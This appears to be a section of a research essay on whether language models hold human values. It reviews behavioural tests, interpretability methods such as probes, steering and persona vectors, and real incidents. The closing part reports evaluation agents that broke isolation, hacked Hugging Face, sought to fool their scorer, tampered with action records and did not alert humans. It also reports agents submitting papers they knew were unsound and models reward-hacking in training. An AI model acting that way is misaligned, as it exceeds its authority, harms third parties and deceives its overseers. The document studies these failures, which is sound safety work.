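The tests are also relevant to different parts of the dispute over whether models share human goals, understand them without adopting them, or only imitate how people talk about them.

| Test | Claim that it could refute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moral labels from base models | Models learn human moral judgements from text | Supports the claim |
| Deep Value Benchmark | Models readily see which value lies behind someone's choices | Counts against it for older models |
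| Consistency of preferences | Models have a stable ranking of outcomes | Supports it for large models |
| Prizes for good work | The ranking acts as a goal | Counts against it for the tasks tested |
| Predictions about oneself | Models have special knowledge of their own conduct | Counts against it |
| Conflicts between goals and harm | The model refuses harm however the choice is presented | Refutes it for Qwen2.5 |

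Evidence that models know human morality is consistent with both the view that they share our goals and the view that they only understand them. It is evidence against crude imitation, but a good enough imitator would need the same knowledge. The writing competitions and the harm conflicts are better tests of whether a model has adopted a goal, because they gave the model something to gain or lose. In both, the wording of the prompt affected behaviour more reliably than we would expect if the models had fixed values. This supports the view that models understand our goals without adopting them, but only for the models and preferences tested, and only if the models took the stakes seriously.

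## Looking inside the network

A model that recognises a test can behave well because it is being tested, and even when it doesn't do this, the result doesn't show what produced the behaviour. Researchers can learn more by examining the network itself. For each token of text, a network keeps a long list of numbers called activations. Each of the network's dozens of layers reads these numbers and adds to them. Parts of a layer called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. Nobody decided what the numbers should represent, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

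### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. To look for logical validity, researchers might record the activations x while a model reads 1,000 arguments, then search for weights w and a constant b that make

w · x + b

positive for valid arguments and negative for invalid ones. If the probe also works on new arguments, the activations contain information about validity.

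The model may not use that information, though. For example, a tiny network might classify arguments using two internal numbers. The first is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, and the second is 1 if the conclusion is believable. The last layer outputs "valid" whenever the second number is 1, regardless of the first. A probe could read validity from the first number with perfect accuracy, even though the network's answers depend only on believability. Only changing the second number would change the answer.

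So researchers also change the network's internal state and watch what the model does. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations with strength α, giving x′ = x + αv, to test whether a representation is enough to produce a behaviour. In patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy some activations from the first run into the second. Suppose the right answer scores 4 points above the wrong one in the first run and 2 points below it in the second, and the patch raises the second result to 1 point above. The patch has then restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference. In ablation, they remove a component, often by fixing its output at its average value, to test whether a behaviour depends on it.

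A single activation usually mixes many properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding each list of activations from a few items in a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction called a feature, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it most.

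Du and colleagues used this method to study what reinforcement learning had changed in a small model. They trained one autoencoder on the model's activations from before, during and after the training, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and mathematical formatting, while some that weakened responded to the units and objects in the problems. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Adding random directions didn't have the same effect. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, as it had with reinforcement learning.

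### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that complete a simple syllogism: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They measured how much higher the model scored the right answer, C, than the plausible but wrong answer, B.

In one experiment, they changed the second B to an unused letter, which gives "All A are B. All D are C." Nothing now connects A to C, so B becomes the right completion. They then copied activations from the intact prompt into this one and recorded which of them moved the model back towards C. Together with other interventions, this revealed a process with four parts:

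1. Some attention heads favour B, because B followed "all A are" in the first premise.
2. Others detect that B has appeared twice.
3. A head in the middle of the network uses this to lower the score for B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a form of error correction, and it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of logic. To test whether it depends on content, they replaced the letters with words. In each case, they checked whether removing the circuit worsened performance and whether the circuit could do the task with the other heads ablated.

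| Content | Example of a correct conclusion | Does performance depend on the circuit? | Is the circuit enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are C | Yes | Yes |
| True premises | All men are mortal | Yes | Mostly |
| False premises | All pilots are blond | Yes | No |

The circuit is therefore independent of content in that the model needs it whatever the subject. But with words, other heads that carry knowledge of the world also affect the answer. When the researchers changed only the first term, which is irrelevant to the choice between B and C, it made almost no difference on average with letters, but with words it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by about three times its original size, although the effect varied widely. The influence of these other heads is a plausible internal source of the belief bias that people and models show on syllogisms.

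Kim and colleagues also tested the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was at least 60% accurate. On eight of the other eleven, the model preferred the wrong term more often than the right one, so it was far from being able to handle syllogisms in general.

A process can be independent of content and still be invalid. A mechanism that only suppressed the repeated term would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. The researchers didn't test invalid arguments of this kind, so the circuit may be a shortcut that happens to agree with logic on common forms.

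Fine-tuning GPT-2 on texts about argument left the circuit's pattern almost unchanged, which suggests that the circuit came from pretraining. GPT-2 dates from 2019, before synthetic reasoning traces were common, so ordinary text was probably enough to produce it. Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns in two Pythia models and a Llama model, and a variant in Qwen2.5. They also found that the heads' contributions became more complex in larger versions of GPT-2. None of these models had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

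### Computing one way and explaining another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models adds two-digit numbers. The model used two pathways at once, one to estimate the total and the other to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

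The mismatch means that the model's explanation didn't come from its calculation. The model described the method taught in school, probably by reproducing one of the many human explanations of addition in its training data, but it used a different method to add. Both methods can give the right total, so the mismatch doesn't mean that the model adds badly.

A reasoning trace is more likely to be a real cause of an answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes the trace first and can use it when answering. But the network also has to compute each line of the trace, and the line may not describe that computation. For example, a model could write "carry the one" at the right point in an addition without using a carry to compute the sum. A trace that cites a rule of inference is therefore evidence that the model can state the rule and identify where it applies, but not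 necessarily that it used the rule. To show that the answer depends on a step, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes too.

How much the trace matters also depends on the task. Writing out steps can greatly improve answers to mathematics problems, but it seems to make less difference when a model chooses between values. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave models short dilemmas with two defensible options. Five models made the same choice with reasoning switched on as without it on 90% to 97% of the items. A classifier could predict the choice from the trace with 85% accuracy, but if a model nearly always makes the same choice without a trace, the trace probably doesn't decide it.

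### Features for characters and traits

The persona selection model implies that a network represents its assistant with features it already used for other characters. Marks and colleagues review evidence for this. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on the finished assistant, so post-training seems to leave most features in place. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that were active when people in the pretraining text showed those traits. Injecting one of these features made the assistant show the corresponding trait. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are also often active during conversations with an assistant.

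Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction called the Assistant Axis. The assistant is at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. Steering a model towards the other end made it seem to forget that it was an AI assistant. The same axis exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people who resemble assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also moved a model away from the assistant end without steering, and its behaviour became less like an assistant's. This is useful evidence because it connects the axis to behaviour in ordinary use.

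Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, offer a systematic way to find such directions. Researchers collect answers that show a trait, such as malice, and answers to the same prompts that show its opposite. At each layer they calculate

v = average activation for the first set − average activation for the second

and they keep the vector from the layer where steering works best. Marks and colleagues report that vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up all caused the corresponding behaviour. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning all changed the strength of these same vectors. Fine-tuning a model to be malicious therefore seems to work partly like telling it to play a malicious character. The vector for evil could also be broken down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text about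 those things.

Researchers may overestimate how much a model reuses features from pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn that these features may be easier to interpret than the ones post-training creates, in which case researchers would mostly find the features from pretraining. A trait also isn't always a goal, since a sarcasm feature can change how an assistant talks without giving it something to pursue.

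### Which values spread together

Liu and colleagues used persona vectors, among other measures of network activity, to predict how training on one value would affect others. To measure these effects, they built 11,188 scenarios that each put two values in conflict. For each of 49 values, they trained models on either 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers or examples of good answers. They computed the vectors from generic examples before this training, so the predictions didn't depend on its results.

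The best correlation was 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. The maximum was below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions and the spread isn't. For example, training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. The vectors therefore captured part of the pattern but left most of it unexplained.

The vectors also helped predict how firmly a model would keep to several values at once. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then put words that violated one of these values into the model's side of the conversation and recorded whether its next answer returned to that value. Models whose six values had more similar vectors returned to the violated value more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions didn't predict this reliably.

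Different base models organised the values in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their maps of which values are similar. This fits the idea that models learn the structure from the human text they were all trained on. But Liu and colleagues didn't alter the vectors during training to see whether the spread changed, so a shared cause, such as the situations in which people usually write about two values, could produce both the similar vectors and the spread.

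### Flipping a choice between values

Didenko and colleagues did alter activations. Their dilemmas set obedience against emancipation, or sacred values against secular ones. They first trained probes on the activations of four open models to tell the two kinds of choice apart. The probes always beat a baseline that guesses the model's usual choice every time, but sometimes only narrowly. For Gemma 2 on obedience against emancipation, the probe was 96.7% accurate and the baseline was 90.0% accurate.

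They then subtracted a model's average activations for one kind of choice from its average activations for the other, and wrote the resulting direction into the network. The table shows how often the model's choice flipped at the layer where the intervention worked best.

| Model | Obedience or emancipation | Sacred or secular | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.7% | 50.0% | 0 and 2 |
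| Qwen3 8B | 76.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| A-vibe | 88.0% | 96.0% | 0 |
| T-lite | 90.9% | 76.0% | 13 and 14 |

These effects are large, but the researchers caution that they don't prove the same signals govern what the models do when nobody intervenes. This caution is reasonable because in three of the models, the intervention worked best at or near the first layer, before the network has done much with the words. A change there may act more like a change to the question than to the model's values. Only T-lite responded most strongly in its middle layers.

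The direction may also represent something other than a value. In 91.5% of the items whose options the researchers could classify automatically, the emancipative or secular option was listed second. A direction that represented "choose the second option" would therefore flip many of the same choices. The researchers set aside 40 control items on which the models agreed, but they didn't record activations for them, so they can't tell whether the intervention was specific to values.

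An experiment across models adds to the doubt. Writing T-lite's sacred–secular direction into Qwen3 flipped Qwen3's choice on all nine items where the two models had disagreed. Yet the directions the researchers found in the two models were almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nine items are very few, and the two results may come from different layers. Still, it seems possible to flip Qwen3's choices without using its own value direction.

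### Whether a self-report has the same cause as the conduct

Models predict their own behaviour poorly in behavioural tests, and even a correct prediction might be unrelated to what produces the behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so. He requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning it would change if the internal state it describes were different.

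Lindsey injected concepts into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. For one trial, he recorded the activity that text in capitals produces, subtracted the activity for a control prompt, and injected the resulting pattern into Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

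In another experiment, Lindsey put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident, but when he injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its internal state, although the injection had also made it claim a word it had never chosen. Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that injection is an unnatural situation.

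Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied whether a report and the conduct it describes share a cause. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about some product. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The researchers drew the preferences at random, so common sense couldn't reveal them, and calculated each product's score as

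score = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + p₄a₄ + p₅a₅

where each *a* is an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *p* is its weight for that character. During training, the model saw only which product was the right choice. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its weights. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well without learning to describe their choices.

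The change seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. The later version of the model stored them about five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. Atkinson and colleagues tested this idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. Training all its layers didn't teach it to report accurately, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made its reports much more accurate.

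To compare causes directly, the researchers added small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. They trained 32 pairs, using the same new character and data for both adapters in a pair. The model chose well with all 64 adapters, but only the late version reported accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the late version and 0.08 in the early version.

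The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect. This is good evidence that these adapters' choices and reports used many of the same parameters.

The method can't yet certify a particular model, because the similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate adapters overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be giving the right answer for the wrong reason. All the accurate adapters were built on one model and all the inaccurate ones on another, so some of the difference may come from those models rather than from accuracy. The preferences belonged to characters such as Gregor Samsa, so the result may not extend to what an assistant says about its own values.

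### Which representations do the work

The probes and Liu's correlations only locate information. They would give the same results if the models never used it, as in the tiny network that ignored validity. Steering with persona vectors goes further by showing that a representation can produce a trait. Didenko's patching shows that an intervention can change a choice, but not that a value was responsible.

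Requiring a causal role is stricter, because the representation must also affect the model's behavior when nobody adds to it. The syllogism circuit meets this requirement, since removing it made GPT-2 worse at ordinary syllogisms. Du and colleagues also found that removing a small set of arithmetic features from the model they studied sharply reduced its accuracy in mathematics, while removing control features barely affected it. These are real internal mechanisms for inference, although the syllogism circuit does not amount to a valid rule.

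For goals, the closest match is the feature for morally questionable characters that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened it, and Marks and colleagues report that steering with it could either increase or suppress misaligned behaviour. These results are evidence about how a model acquires a bad character. None of these studies ran a comparable test of a good goal, which would weaken an assistant's representation of honesty, for example, and check whether it then lied in unfamiliar situations where honesty had a downside.

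## What models have done in real work and real incidents

Researchers choose the situations in their experiments, and a model may identify them as tests. In real work, people give models problems because they want the answers. These cases have no control group, and the public hears mainly about the remarkable ones. But they show how models behave when nobody has designed the situation to test their logic or values.

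### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They contain 372 groups of related results. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

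An open problem is a good test of inference only if it is really unsolved, because then a model can't have memorised the solution. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list of problems had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts.

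Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the results without Lean proofs may be wrong.

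The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have checked hundreds of research papers in a day.

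Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are the majority. Some papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

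### Why a checked proof doesn't certify the reasoner

Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms or from results it has already checked. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step. In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs for ten other open problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that they contained no such gaps.

Lean checks only the finished proof, so it would accept the same text from a careful mathematician or from a program typing at random. As with pass@k, a model that rarely succeeds will probably produce a correct proof if it has enough attempts, and Lean would certify that proof however many attempts had failed before it.

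A long, correct proof is evidence of competence even if it was selected from many attempts. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, each with the same independent chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins it. To succeed once in a thousand attempts, a model must get each step right with probability 0.001^(1/200), or about 96.6%, which it couldn't achieve by guessing. But if people see only the successful attempt, they can't distinguish this model from one that succeeds every time.

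The timing of the checks also matters. If a system sends each step to Lean and discards the ones that Lean rejects, the checker supplies the standard of validity, and the model only has to suggest plausible steps. OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. This suggests that the model found most of the argument before Lean checked it, though it doesn't rule out other checks along the way.

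Finally, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, so a person has to check the definitions. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally included every odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture.

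### Four thousand problems

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The 372 groups of results equal about 9% of 4,000, which isn't a success rate because a group can cover several problems and OpenAI may have left out less interesting solutions. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. When OpenAI announced its ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) had likewise noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had tried.

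Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, its successes are weaker evidence of how it would do on questions that people choose.

The manuscripts are still strong evidence that a model can produce long, valid arguments about unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. Without details of the model's training, we also can't tell from them whether it learned to do this from ordinary text, demonstrations or rewards.

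### Two rejected papers

Mathematics has a clearer standard for a finished argument than most research, where someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. They gave each question to an agent (a model that works on its own with software tools) running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, and further money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

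The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. The agent tried six hand-designed signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's own final review made nearly the same criticism, saying that six failures didn't establish the conclusion. The agent could therefore state the right standard and recognise that the paper didn't meet it, but it submitted the paper anyway.

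The agents asked copies of the model to review their work. The reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had many of the same faults, so they weren't limited to one model.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to present a failure as a discovery. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

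Selection could account for part of the contrast with OpenAI's manuscripts, because OpenAI chose which results to publish, while Kirgis and colleagues reported both of their cases. A model that succeeded on 9% of questions would fail on both questions in a random pair 83% of the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They gained control of some of the company's systems and downloaded private code.

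OpenAI invited staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

Each agent had to obtain a piece of hidden data by exploiting one particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had received an impossible task by accident. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. They expected a scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have submitted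 the data and passed.

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The table shows the most common motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
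| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |

An AI model classified each agent's main motive as understanding the scorer in about 60% of cases and finding solutions or records in about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

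### Three explanations of the attack

One explanation is that the agents had learned from rewards to aim for a passing score. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, found a way to access the original, submitted a copy and earned the reward. In most training tasks, doing the work and aiming for a passing score lead to the same behaviour, as getting the coin and running to the right did in CoinRun. They lead to different behaviour when the task is impossible, and these agents tried to get a passing score anyway.

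The agents' attempts to hide things also fit this explanation. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, yet they seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. They rarely tried to hide anything from people. METR suggests that their indifference about the written reasoning may come from training, since OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning, but METR also considers other causes.

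Pursuit of a personal score can't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others, though some of these volunteers thought they had little chance of passing anyway. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. That training may also have rewarded helping other agents.

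The second explanation is that the agents pursued a legitimate task too far. OpenAI's technical report supports this by describing the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation. But the instructions allowed only the intended route, and many agents were confident that this route was impossible. An agent that cared about the task itself would have had reason to report this. These agents instead looked for ways to appear to have succeeded. Persistence probably made the attack larger, but it doesn't explain the attempts to fool the scorer.

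The third explanation is that the agents had values they could state but didn't apply. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

The agents' scruples did sometimes change what they did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to data, but dropped the idea after a third vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security. The veto was odd, since the agents were in the middle of a much more serious intrusion. Perhaps deceiving a person resembled the cases in safety training more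 closely than attacking a server did, in which case the agents' ethics depended on surface resemblance.

This explanation is compatible with the other two because it concerns what failed to restrain the agents rather than what drove them. The evidence fits best with a learned tendency to satisfy scorers, strengthened by persistence and cooperation, and only weakly restrained by values the agents could state. A better test would give agents impossible tasks and tell half of them that nobody would score the result. If the cheating stopped in that half, the score was probably the goal. The test would be hard to run on the main model because OpenAI has deactivated it. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

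### How common such behaviour is

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. If there were 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, over 90% joined. The 3.5% figure counts agents that may never have had the opportunity to join, while the 90% figure covers agents that had already found an unauthorised way to communicate. The agents were copies of two models and read one another's messages, so their choices weren't independent.

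Other models and other companies have had the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that the problem is continuing, but it doesn't help choose between the three explanations of the July attack, because all three predict that a model will sometimes exceed its authority.

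There is also evidence of good conduct. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant cheating, even though the agents had days to invent a better result. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The researchers found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which was instructed to check, caught all of them.

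OpenAI emphasises that its customers use models under different conditions. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of hacking task. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Both the test and the figure are the company's own. The result is reassuring about the product but less so about the model's values, since a firmly held goal should depend much less on the surrounding instructions.

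OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. If so, good conduct in ordinary use provides little evidence about what a model would do in that situation. Suppose one session in 100,000 combines an impossible task with a chance to cheat, and a model cheats in 90% of those sessions. In a million sessions it would cheat about nine times, or 0.0009% of the time. A model that cheated in only 10% of such sessions would cheat about once. Both would look almost perfectly behaved, and a developer could tell them apart only by counting how often each had the chance to cheat.
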